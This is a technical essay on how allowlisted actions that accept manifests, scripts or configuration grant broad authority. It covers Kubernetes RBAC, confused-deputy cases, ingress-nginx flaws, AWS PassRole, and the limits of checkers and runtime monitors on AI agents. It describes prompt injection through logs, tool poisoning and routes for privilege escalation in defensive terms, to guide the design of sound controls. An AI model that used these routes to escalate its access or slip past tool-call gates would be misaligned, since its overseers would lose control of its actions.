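# When a permitted action accepts code, scripts or configuration as its argument

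## Permitted actions, their arguments and the programs that interpret them

An allowlist is a list of what a person or program may do; the system that enforces it refuses everything else. The *allowlist* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a documented list of elements that a policy decision allows, with "whitelist" as the older name. NIST also records the underlying rule, which is to deny everything by default and allow by exception. The elements can be websites, email senders or programs on an office laptop. For people who keep software services running, they are often actions, such as restarting a service, reading its logs (the running record of its activity) or deploying a new version.

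A list of permitted actions leaves part of each request, its argument, unspecified. Short lists still appeal to the people who have to approve them, because a reviewer can read ten entries in a minute and feel sure of knowing the worst that could happen.

An argument is the value supplied with an action. In `restart(billing)`, "restart" is the action and "billing", the name of a service, is the argument. An allowlist typically specifies which actions are permitted and leaves the argument to whoever makes the request. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which AI models use outside software, also separates the two. Each tool has a name and a schema, a formal description of the parameters it expects, and the model decides when to call the tool and what values to give the parameters.

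The interpreter is the program that reads the argument and acts on it. For `restart(billing)`, the interpreter only looks up one name and restarts one service. A shell, the program behind the text window in which engineers type commands, does far more because its argument can be any command available on the machine. Whether a piece of text counts as data or as a program depends on what reads it. For example, a shell runs a script that a text editor would only display.

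A running program also needs credentials, which determine what it can access. Credentials are keys, tokens and service accounts (identities that belong to programs instead of people). According to *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), in automated software pipelines the system usually verifies the credential first, then assigns permissions based on the organisation's policy. Neither step requires anyone to look at the argument.

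### Systems that pass programs around

Four technologies hand code or configuration from one program to another as a matter of routine.

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is automation that builds, tests and releases software when its source changes. Chandramouli and colleagues describe a series of stages that turn code from in-house, open-source and commercial repositories into packages ready for production. Testing code usually means running it, so a pipeline routinely runs code that other people wrote.

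Infrastructure as code means defining servers, networks and permissions in files that a tool reads and acts on. Terraform is one such tool. *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?*, by its maker HashiCorp, contrasts this method with using a graphical interface. A Terraform file describes the desired end state, and the tool works out what to create or destroy, and in which order.

A manifest is a file that describes what should run on a cluster (a set of machines that run software together) and with which settings. In Kubernetes, the most widely used cluster software, the manifest describes the state its author wants and the cluster maintains that state, according to Kubernetes' *Glossary*. Several programs interpret the manifest. Controllers compare the cluster's current state with the desired one and make changes, and a kubelet on each machine makes sure that the right containers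 (packages holding an application and its dependencies) are running.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent with tools as at least one generative AI model combined with software that lets the model act. The model only writes a request, and the software carries it out. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system built around this separation, in which the model proposes an action and the host application authorises it.

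### Four kinds of argument

Arguments differ widely in how much they let the requester decide. The *Amazon EKS MCP Server Tools Reference* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows this range. It lists tools, still in preview release, that an AI agent can use on Kubernetes clusters hosted on AWS.

Some arguments accept only values from a fixed set. An AWS tool that drafts manifests has a setting with two valid values, "internal" and "internet-facing". The choice can matter a great deal, since the second exposes an application to the public, but the tool's author could think through both outcomes in advance. Sometimes a list of fixed values also includes an open-ended option. AWS's tool for querying logs accepts four named types of log, or the name of any custom log group.

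Other arguments are free text that the receiving program treats as data. A florist treats a card message the same way, printing whatever the customer writes without acting on it. AWS's documentation search accepts a query in any words and only runs a search.

That safety depends entirely on the interpreter. Programs that pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command used to let the visitor add commands of their own. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the usual database language. Parameterised queries prevent it by keeping the text separate from the command. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine then cannot interpret the text as an instruction, whatever it contains. Build pipelines have the same weakness. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques,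 mentions that an attacker can craft the names of branches (parallel lines of development in a code repository) to exploit a pipeline that trusts them.

A reference, such as a web address, a version tag or the name of a container image, identifies something for a program to fetch later. AWS's manifest-drafting tool, for example, requires an image address that includes a tag. The address is one short line and contains none of the image's code.

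An argument can also be a program, or configuration that an interpreter carries out. A common example is a spreadsheet with macros. In AWS's list the clearest case is `apply_yaml`, whose main argument is the text of one or more manifests for the cluster to put into effect. Another parameter sets the namespace, the compartment of the cluster where the new objects belong. AWS describes this namespace as a default for resources whose text does not already specify one, so it does not limit where the manifests can create objects.

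Configuration can contain a program, though it rarely looks like one. Most of a Kubernetes manifest consists of names, labels and numbers, so a reader can easily mistake it for a completed form, but it can also specify a command for a container to run. *Define a Command and Arguments for a Container*, a short Kubernetes tutorial, explains that this command overrides the image's default. The command can be a shell, with an entire script as its argument.

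### Why a name can do as much as a program

Naming a program for the system to fetch has the same effect as pasting the program into the request, once the interpreter has run it. Kubernetes' *Images* describes container images as "executable software bundles", so someone who is allowed to put any image name in a request can run any program the cluster can download, including one they wrote. A reviewer reading the request sees the image's name and version number, but not the program itself.

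Unlike pasted text, a name can also change meaning after someone has approved it. An image name usually ends in a tag, often a version number, and a tag can move from one image to another. If the author omits the tag, Kubernetes assumes "latest". If the code behind a tag changes in the registry, the server that stores the images, a cluster can end up running old and new code at the same time under one name.

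This affects even simple actions, such as restarting a service. Kubernetes has a setting that makes the cluster look up what an image's name currently refers to in the registry every time it launches a container. It applies this setting by default to images with the tag "latest" or no tag. A restart, whose only argument is the service's name, can then start code that nobody at the company has looked at. Whoever last moved the tag chose that code, not the person who requested the restart.

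Kubernetes also accepts a digest in place of a tag. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's exact contents, so it always refers to the same image. Using one is an example of pinning, which guarantees that the code stays the same from approval to launch. However, pinning doesn't restrict which code is chosen, so a requester who can supply any digest can still run any program.

References can point to configuration as well as to finished software. In the Kubernetes tutorial on commands, readers create a container from a manifest at a web address, and that manifest names an image for the cluster to fetch. The term "code-bearing argument" can cover all of these cases. It means an argument that is a program, contains one, names one to fetch, or is configuration that causes one to run.

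### An assistant with three actions

Take an operations assistant responsible for 20 services at some company. The assistant could be a person on the night shift or an AI agent. Its allowlist has three entries:

- `read_logs(service)` returns the recent logs of one service.
- `restart(service)` stops one service and starts it again.
- `apply_manifest(text)` submits a manifest to the cluster, which puts it into effect.

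`read_logs` and `restart` each take one of 20 names as an argument, so together they allow 40 different requests, which a careful reviewer could check in an afternoon. No reviewer could check every possible request to `apply_manifest`, because its argument is whatever text the assistant writes. The company still has a sound reason to include `apply_manifest`, because restarting a service does not correct a wrong setting, and somebody has to be able to correct it at any hour.

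Assistants roughly like this are already on the market. AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026. The agent investigates incidents and takes on operations tasks on demand, in Amazon's cloud and outside it. AWS's Kubernetes tools for agents include one that retrieves logs and another, `apply_yaml`, that does the same thing as `apply_manifest`. AWS Labs' *EKS MCP Server* describes a setup in which the server starts in read-only mode and a single optional setting enables `apply_yaml` and four other tools, one of which adds permissions to an existing role in the customer's account. An administrator who wants the assistant to fix problems as well as describe them has to decide whether to turn that setting on.

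The policy gives the assistant permission to take three actions. This permission is distinct from the assistant's authority, which is every effect it can cause directly or through the programs it may use. Which effects does the allowlist still rule out?

### Who chooses the argument

The answer matters more because the assistant that makes a request may not be the one who decided what went into it.

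With AI agents, one way this happens is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers technology in the US government, similarly describes agent hijacking as an attack in which the agent takes in data containing malicious instructions. The material might be a web page, a support ticket, a code comment or a log, since services routinely record what strangers send them. The assistant can therefore take in outsiders' text through `read_logs`, the mildest action on its list, and it can also call `apply_manifest`.

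Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. As Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from the text so far, and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. An agent may therefore treat free text as instructions even when it is meant only as data. Researchers are working on detecting prompt injection, and on training models to prioritise real instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. The NCSC still thinks it very possible that no one will ever mitigate the problem completely, the way developers can with SQL injection.

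The other routes are older and also work on people and ordinary software. A malicious insider, such as the disgruntled employees and contractors Chandramouli and colleagues have in mind, uses access that the employer granted for honest work. A thief with a stolen credential can do whatever its owner could, and a system that checks only the credential cannot distinguish between them. A compromised supplier doesn't need to make a request, because the altered code arrives under a name the customer already uses and trusts. Agents are also exposed to a variant of this that Jin and colleagues list as tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model.

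An engineer can also mistakenly submit the test cluster's manifest to the live cluster, and the controllers will carry it out just as they would the right one. AI agents can go wrong without an attacker too. NIST's 2026 request includes among the security risks models that nobody has tampered with but that satisfy the letter of a task and miss its purpose, or pursue an objective their developers never intended.

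## Why a short list of permitted actions can grant almost unlimited authority

A reviewer who wants to know what the operations assistant's allowlist still rules out has to examine the assistant's authority, not just its three permissions. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through others.

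In one example, Alice may read the Unix password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, although his permissions never changed and nobody broke a rule. His authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her behaviour, and no table of permissions records her behaviour.

Most software grants authority far more freely than Alice does. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in a window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the widely used systems of 2003, it ran with all the authority of the user who started it, so it could also have read that user's email.

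The authority a program needs depends heavily on how it receives its arguments. The Unix program `cp`, which copies a file, receives two file names as text and opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file, `cp` needs the power to open all of them. Another program, `cat`, can make the same copy from two files that the shell has already opened for it, so it could do the job with access to only those two files.

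### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Giving a program a name to look up is more dangerous when the program has privileges that its caller lacks. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own file, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

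The customer was allowed to run a compiler and choose a file name. The file name contained no code, but it could still do damage because the compiler looked it up with its own permissions, not the customer's.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could have rejected file names in its home directory, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to write there. Rejecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected. The conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its caller and its licence, and could not specify which one to use. The engineers added a system call for choosing between them, but soon found applications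 that needed more than two.

Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A caller passes an open file instead of a name, as with `cat`, so a caller who can't open the billing file can't pass it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of this problem.

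The NCSC recommends thinking about prompt injection in the same terms, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The operations assistant fits the description because it reads log entries that strangers wrote and acts with the company's credentials. `apply_manifest` is worse than Tymshare's compiler in one respect, because whoever supplies a manifest chooses what the action does as well as what it affects. The compiler's customer could choose which file to ruin, but the compiler still only wrote debugging output.

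### The argument in symbols

Let L be the allowlist and X(a) the set of arguments that an action a accepts. Let K be the interpreter's credentials, and E(a, x, K) the effects that can follow when the interpreter carries out a with the argument x. The holder's authority is the union of all these sets, which means every effect that appears in at least one of them:

A(L) = ⋃ E(a, x, K), over every a in L and every x in X(a)

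Let R(K) be everything that any program could bring about while holding K. No request can go beyond it, so A(L) always lies inside R(K). Now suppose that one action on the list, p, accepts any program as its argument. For each effect in R(K) there is, by definition, some program that causes it, and p accepts that program. So p contributes all of R(K) by itself:

A(L) = R(K), whatever else is in L

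Someone who can run any program under a set of credentials can do anything those credentials allow. If K also covers the effects of the other actions on the list, removing those actions doesn't reduce this authority, so a list with p and two other entries grants as much authority as a list with p and two hundred others.

Many systems give each action separate credentials. The total authority is then everything the credentials of the code-accepting action can reach, plus anything else the other actions can reach. Trimming the other actions reduces only what they add.

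In the assistant's case, `read_logs` and `restart` allow 40 distinct calls. That count is useful because a reviewer can write the expected result beside each call (as long as nobody moves the image tags). `apply_manifest` accepts text, and with the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, the number of possible 1,000-character texts has 1,978 digits. This second count isn't useful, because the cluster would reject nearly all of those texts as invalid and huge numbers of the rest would have identical effects.

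Suppose the security team shortens the list by removing `restart` and `read_logs`. If the manifest tool's credentials can replace a running service, the assistant can still stop and start all 20 services. Removing `read_logs` matters only if those credentials can't reach the logs. The list is now two-thirds shorter, but the assistant's authority may be unchanged. Removing `apply_manifest` instead would have limited the assistant to the 40 calls.

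*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a gate that accepts actions only from a finite vocabulary, and proves that nothing the model writes can trigger an action that is outside the vocabulary or that the gate's policy denies. Such a gate would prevent the assistant from performing a fourth action, but the assistant could still delete a database if a program it submitted through `apply_manifest` could do that. The policy can check an action's parameters as well as its name, so the theorem's practical value depends on what the policy can determine from a manifest.

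### Where the limit is now

This authority is still limited, but by the credentials, network rules and time limits of whatever interprets the argument, rather than by the list of permitted actions. A program can't open a database without the right credentials, contact a machine that the network blocks, or keep running after the system has stopped it. If K opens only one test database, arbitrary code can do anything to that database, and many companies would accept that.

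Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to estimate such a bound. One considers only how the permissions are arranged and assumes that every program might do anything its permissions allow. The other also considers how particular programs behave, which gives a tighter bound. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds. A reviewer can use the tighter one for `restart`, because its code already exists and does one thing. The code behind `apply_manifest` arrives with the request, so the reviewer can't study its behaviour beforehand and has to estimate the bound from the permissions alone.

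The permissions may also allow more than they appear to. A program can use some credentials to obtain others. If it has access to the AWS tool that adds permissions to a role, for example, it can reach whatever it can grant itself. R(K) also includes anything the program can get a more privileged program to do, as Tymshare's customer did with the compiler. A time limit restricts how long a program runs but not how long its effects last, so a one-minute job can create an account that lasts for years.

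A 1976 paper by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that it is easy to design rules for changing permissions that make it impossible to calculate how far permissions might spread. Miller and Shapiro note that people often misread the paper as proof that the calculation is never possible. Researchers have proved that it is possible for at least three protection systems.

### A service name compared with a program

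Every argument widens authority to some extent. `restart` grants more authority when it accepts any of 20 services than when it accepts only one, and Hardy's customer did damage by supplying only a name. So one could object that `apply_manifest` differs from the other two actions only in degree.

The number of possible arguments doesn't measure the difference, as it ought to if the difference were one of degree. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models each action of an AI agent as a type combined with some data. A handful of types gives infinitely many actions if the data can take infinitely many values. For instance, a payment tool might accept any amount of money. Yet a rule that caps each recipient's daily total keeps the tool under control, and needs only one running total per recipient per day. A reviewer can state the most that any recipient could receive in a day without considering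 each amount.

The difference is who decides what the operation does. Whoever wrote `restart` fixed its steps before anyone made a request, and the name only selects the service to restart. Even if the company grew to 2,000 services, the reviewer would still ask only what happens if each one stops for a minute. When the argument is a program, the requester writes the steps, so a reviewer who has examined 19 programs still knows nothing about the twentieth.

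Hardy's case falls between the two. The file name only selected a target, but from a set of files that nobody had listed. A fixed list of permitted names would have protected the billing records, but it would also have ruined the feature, because customers wanted the output in their own files.

### Judging a program before it runs

The company might accept all this and have software inspect each program before it runs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Similar results hold for what a program visibly does, such as whether it ever deletes the customer database.

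Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden action, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. Any other computation could replace the search. A checker that correctly judged every such program could therefore predict whether any given computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

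Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, so a checker can still answer questions about its text, such as whether a manifest names an image from the company's own registry. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker may well be right about most of the ones it meets. The designer has to let the checker reject some safe programs, let it accept some unsafe ones, or restrict the language so that the hard cases can't arise, for example to a language whose programs always finish.

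It is often sensible for a checker to reject some safe programs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that no checker can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually finishes, but that one can decide whether it finishes within 100 steps. The checker runs the program for up to 100 steps on every input the program could read in that time. If the checker accepts only programs that pass this test, every program it accepts will finish, but it will also reject a safe program that needs 101 steps.

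A time limit on the program makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must do about as much work on some programs as running them for the whole permitted time. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and ran them for various numbers of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe program among those that could be classified. The difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker. The results are therefore reassuring if the concern is an engineer submitting the wrong file by mistake, but much less so if a stranger's text may have influenced the manifest. Random programs are also a poor guide to what real agents submit, and Pérez-Acle does not present the figures as an estimate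 of that.

### Stopping a program while it runs

A monitor can enforce some rules on a program without predicting everything the program will do. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe each step and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite point in the run. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on, it halts the program at any attempt to send.

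Access control is a rule of this type. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that an AI agent "only accesses approved APIs" by blocking each unapproved request. (An API is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs.) *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) calls this property undecidable, which is correct for a checker that must predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The paper dismisses runtime monitors on the grounds that they observe effects when the damage may already be done, but Schneider's monitors act before the forbidden step. Similarly, *The Two Boundaries* (2026) presents a choice between restricting the language and accepting that behaviour is undecidable. A monitor is a third option for anyone who only needs to enforce a prohibition.

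Some rules can't be enforced by any such monitor. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, and you can't learn that from a single run. Nor can a monitor ever detect a violation of the rule that everyone eventually gets access to a resource, because access might still come later. Hamlen and colleagues later found that Schneider's conditions are slightly too broad. The conditions include some policies that no real monitor can enforce, so they set only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce.

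Ray reaches a comparable result for gates that approve or block an AI agent's tool calls. If the answers to the questions in its policy are reliable, a gate can enforce prohibitions whose violations it can detect from the history so far. It can't guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it has to approve or block the payment while it's still unknown whether the confirmation will come.

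For the operations assistant, where the monitor sits matters more than its logic. Schneider's method requires that every relevant step reach the monitor and that the program can't tamper with it. He warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that whoever writes the policy has to find them all. A gate on the assistant's tool calls receives `apply_manifest` as a single step. Once the gate approves that step, the program starts somewhere else, and it reads files and opens connections without making any more tool calls. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a mechanism that can't observe the critical events will fail however much computing power it has. To enforce a rule about what the program does, the company needs a monitor where the program runs.

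### How configuration turned into code

An action can also begin to accept programs years after someone approved it, because the format of its argument has grown.

Language-theoretic security applies the mathematics of formal languages to software flaws. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treat every input format as a language and the code that reads it as a machine for recognising that language. Simple formats need only simple machines, which always finish by accepting or rejecting the input. The most expressive formats need a machine as powerful as a general-purpose computer, which a malicious input can make run forever or carry out computations of the attacker's choosing. They therefore advise designers to use a parser (the part of a program that reads input) strong enough for the format and no stronger. Their examples of formats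 that are already too complex include PDF, partly because a PDF file can contain JavaScript, and the combination of HTML5 and CSS3. Sergey Bratus, who also contributed to the paper, told Dark Reading that code for handling complex data is effectively a virtual machine, "making any input a program".

Configuration formats tend to gain features of programming languages as people try to avoid repetitive work. *Configuration Specifics*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who run its services, describes how this happens. A team starts with a plain data file for each server. As the files multiply, people get tired of making the same change in twelve places, so somebody adds a `count` field to the description of a virtual machine so that one entry can produce several. That field is an instruction to repeat something rather than a description of a machine, and it needs an interpreter.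 Other formats acquire rules for inserting values into text, until strings that look like "just data" contain complex code.

Google invented several configuration systems with faults of this kind, and now advises using a language designed for configuration from the start. It also warns against systems that make changes to the outside world while still evaluating the configuration. At the extreme, engineers can't debug a file without paying for the cloud machines it reserves.

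Many other well-known formats have become Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation. Masella's *Configuration Pinocchio* surveyed the configuration of seven common programs and found this to be true of the rules for rewriting web addresses in Apache and NGINX, two widely used web servers. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* adds the mail server Sendmail and the page templates of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. A 2024 conference talk, *Configuration Languages Are the Bane of Our Existence*, called Sendmail's configuration file "an early sign everybody ignored". When a web server's settings format becomes Turing-complete, the wording of an allowlist entry such as "edit the web server's settings" stays the same, even though the entry now permits much more.

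Turing-completeness is a poor measure of danger because it makes a file's behaviour hard to predict but gives the file no access to anything. In Miller and Shapiro's model, code can affect the world only through the objects it can reach. They compare a properly confined program to a pocket calculator with no wires coming out of it. Such a program might run forever, but it can't read or change the billing records. As Google notes, Kubernetes comes with no configuration language of its own, and its manifests are plain data without loops. A manifest can nevertheless name a program for the cluster to run and the credentials that program will hold.

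## Deployment manifests and cloud jobs

Suppose the operations assistant submits a manifest that starts a new copy of the billing service. `apply_manifest` sends the text to the cluster's API server, the program that handles requests to read or change the cluster. According to Kubernetes, the request must pass authentication, authorisation and admission, in that order, before the server stores anything.

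Authentication establishes who sent the request. The server typically uses a certificate or token to determine the sender's username and sometimes a list of groups. It rejects the request if it can't identify the sender by any of its methods.

To authorise the request, the server then checks the username, the requested action and the affected object against the cluster's policies. In Kubernetes' example, a user named Bob may read pods in one namespace. (A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs: one or more containers that start together on the same machine.) The server refuses if Bob tries to create or change anything in that namespace, or to read pods in another.

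Most Kubernetes clusters use role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators define roles and assign them to users and service accounts. As Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* explains, each rule in a role lists types of object, such as pods, and the verbs the holder may use on them, such as `get`, `update` or `create`. A rule can restrict `update` to one named object, but it can't restrict `create` in this way.

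For the billing request, the role check therefore receives the assistant's username, the verb `create`, the type "pods" and the namespace. It would receive the same information if the manifest specified an image nobody at the company had heard of, or access to the billing database's password.

Admission is the first stage where the cluster can check the manifest's contents. Separate modules called admission controllers can read the whole object and change or reject it. A request needs approval from only one authorisation module to reach this stage, but any one admission controller can reject it. How much this protects the cluster depends on the rules the administrator has set up, so a cluster with no rule about images will accept any image.

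If the object passes, the server checks that it is valid and writes it to storage. At this point the cluster has only recorded a description. The program starts after the cluster assigns the new pod to a machine and the kubelet there fetches the image.

Many manifests describe a Deployment instead of a single pod. A Deployment is an object that keeps a chosen number of identical pods running, and controllers create those pods using their own credentials. A role that allows `create` on Deployments but not on pods therefore still lets its holder run programs.

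### What comes with permission to create a workload

*Role Based Access Control Good Practices* for Kubernetes 1.35 states that permission to create workloads (pods and the objects that manage them) in a namespace implicitly gives access to many other resources there, because a manifest can mount them in a pod. These include Secrets, which hold passwords and keys, ConfigMaps, which hold settings, and PersistentVolumes, which hold stored data. An assistant that can create workloads but has no permission to read Secrets can therefore still start a program that reads them.

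Pods can also run as any service account in the namespace, so whoever writes the manifest can use the access of all of them. The earlier calculation of the assistant's authority treated the interpreter's credentials, K, as fixed. Here the argument selects the credentials as well as the program. If S is the set of service accounts in the namespace, permission to create any pod gives its holder at least

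⋃ R(s), over every s in S

where R(s) is the earlier R(K) with the account s as the credentials.

One account with broad permissions is enough to make this union large. Suppose somebody installed a backup tool in the billing namespace and gave its account access to every Secret in the cluster. Everyone who can create a pod in that namespace also has that access, although nobody has edited their roles.

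Kubernetes generally prevents users from creating a role with more rights than they already have, unless an administrator has granted them the verb `escalate`. Starting a pod under a more powerful account doesn't trigger this check, because it doesn't create or change a role.

The access can extend beyond the namespace. A privileged pod runs without most of the usual barriers between a container and the machine, or node, that hosts it. Kubernetes warns that users who can run one can gain access to the node, and potentially further access from there. A program with unrestricted access to a node's files can read other containers' data and misuse the kubelet's credentials. Where administrators don't fully trust the people creating pods, Kubernetes recommends enforcing one of its stricter Pod Security Standards, which limit what a manifest may request.

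Someone who can create any PersistentVolume can also gain access to the node's own disk by creating a volume that points to it. Kubernetes advises that only trusted administrators create volumes by hand. Other users can submit a PersistentVolumeClaim, which requests storage without defining where it comes from.

Verb names can mislead a reviewer. `list` on Secrets returns their contents as well as their names. `get` is usually read-only, but on the resource that relays requests to the kubelet, it lets the holder run commands in every pod on a node, and those requests bypass admission control and the audit log.

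Kubernetes therefore advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak, and to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust. If the operations assistant's 20 services all share a namespace, a manifest for the canteen's lunch menu can mount the billing database's password. Separate namespaces prevent that only if the assistant can't create workloads in the billing namespace.

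Kubernetes defaults can give a pod some access that its manifest doesn't request. According to Google Cloud's guide, a pod whose manifest names no service account gets the namespace's `default` account, and Kubernetes automatically gives the pod a token for its account. Google recommends creating a separate account for each workload, granting nothing to `default`, and turning off the automatic token for pods that don't need it. These measures help if an attacker breaks into an honestly configured program, but they do little against a hostile manifest. Such a manifest can name another account, and it can turn the token back on because the pod's setting overrides the account's.

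### The web-server configuration behind a routing rule

A manifest that starts no program can still give its author wide authority if a controller translates it into a more powerful language. An Ingress is a Kubernetes object that describes how outside traffic should reach an application, for instance by sending visitors at a certain web address to the billing service. It has no effect until a separate program, called an ingress controller, acts on it.

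The Kubernetes project's ingress-nginx controller translated each Ingress into configuration for the nginx web server. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974*, a March 2025 notice, announced fixes for five flaws and urged the software's users, more than 40% of Kubernetes administrators, to act immediately. Four of the flaws were in how the controller handled particular pieces of nginx configuration. A specially crafted Ingress could make nginx misbehave in various ways, including revealing Secrets.

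By default, the controller could read every Secret in the cluster, so permission to create an Ingress could often lead to control of the whole cluster. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the controller processed the text with its own cluster-wide access, even though the person who created the Ingress might have had access to only one namespace. A reviewer who saw `create` and "ingresses" in a role would have had little reason to suspect that the role could expose passwords.

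The fifth flaw, CVE-2025-1974, scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It was in ingress-nginx's admission controller, which checked each Ingress and warned users about mistakes before they took effect. Anything on the pod network, which connects the cluster's pods, could exploit the configuration flaws through this controller without credentials or permission to create an Ingress. In many common setups, every workload in the company's private cloud network could reach the pod network, and sometimes anyone on the corporate network could too.

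The maintainers fixed all five flaws in versions 1.12.1 and 1.11.5. Unpatched clusters were safer without the validation feature, so the maintainers advised administrators who couldn't upgrade right away to turn it off, and to turn it back on after upgrading. A program that must process configuration to check it is also an interpreter, and it needs the same protection as other interpreters.

These fixes addressed mistakes in the translation, but ingress-nginx also had a feature that skipped it. "Snippets" let users add arbitrary nginx directives through annotations, which are free-form notes attached to a Kubernetes object. The software accepted these directives by design, so the remedy was to do without the feature. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* cites snippets as an example of an option that people once considered helpful and later saw as a serious security flaw.

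It is hard to tell how much the design was to blame, because the project was also understaffed, and with more people it might have found the flaws sooner. For years only one or two developers had maintained it, after work and at weekends. They announced a plan to build a replacement, but few people offered to help and it never matured.

However, the committees that steer Kubernetes and handle its security flaws didn't think more staff would have been enough. In Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), they blamed accumulated technical debt and "fundamental design decisions that exacerbate security flaws", and judged that continued maintenance was no longer reasonable or even possible, whatever resources appeared. Tabitha Sable, co-chair of the project's security group, had once described the software as "a never-ending CVE piñata", according to The Stack's *There is no number of maintainers of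 dedicated engineers that can safely*. (CVE is the public catalogue of software flaws.)

In their statement, the committees said that about half of cloud-native environments used ingress-nginx, citing research by the monitoring company Datadog, and warned that no alternative was a drop-in replacement. Strong (2026), one of the maintainers, announced the last versions on 13 March 2026 in *Ingress-nginx final releases*. Kubernetes' security team would not patch flaws reported after the retirement.

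Existing installations kept running, which made the retirement easy to overlook. Jørgenrud (November 2026) reported in *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes* that nginx had received fixes for a series of critical flaws, but users of the retired controller had none. Martin Ehrnst, a consultant who has moved several clusters to newer technology, feared that many companies had put off the move until the last minute.

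### Starting a cloud job under another identity

The large cloud providers offer many versions of a `run_job` action, which runs a program the customer supplies. The program often needs access to the customer's files or databases, so the customer attaches an identity to it, called a role on AWS and a service account on Google Cloud. The program and the name of the identity are both arguments of the request, and both affect what the job can do.

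AWS gives the example of a user, Alice, who isn't allowed to do anything in S3, Amazon's file storage. If Alice can start a job with a role that has access to S3, the job can act there on her behalf. Kubernetes allows this kind of indirect access within a namespace, according to its own guidance. AWS requires a second permission, PassRole, which determines which roles a user may pass to a service.

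AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* describes a developer creating a function on Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. AWS refuses the request unless the developer has permission both to create functions and to pass the IAM role named in the request. The role must also belong to the same AWS account as the developer, and its trust policy must allow Lambda to use it. Lambda uses the role whenever the function runs.

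In the notation above, PassRole replaces S with a set of roles that the administrator chooses. If the administrator writes a wildcard instead of naming roles, the developer may pass any role in the account. The trust requirement still excludes roles that Lambda can't use, but many roles may remain. AWS warns that a wildcard can allow unintended privilege escalation.

The safer options are to name each role or to group roles under a path, so that developers can pass application roles but not the security team's. A separate AWS help page recommends naming a specific role, partly to prevent the confused deputy problem. AWS warns that rules based on role tags don't work reliably for PassRole.

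AWS checks PassRole when someone creates a resource with a role or assigns a new role to an existing resource. It doesn't repeat the check each time the code runs. Replacing a function's code without changing its role doesn't trigger the check either, so an administrator who has restricted PassRole still has to decide who may modify functions that already have powerful roles.

PassRole also leaves no entry of its own in AWS's activity log, because it is a permission, not a request. To learn which role someone passed, an investigator has to find the log entry for the request that created or changed the function.

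Google Cloud has a similar permission, `actAs`. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, a user starting a job under a service account needs `actAs` on that account and permission to create the resource that runs the job. Code running on the resource can then obtain the account's credentials.

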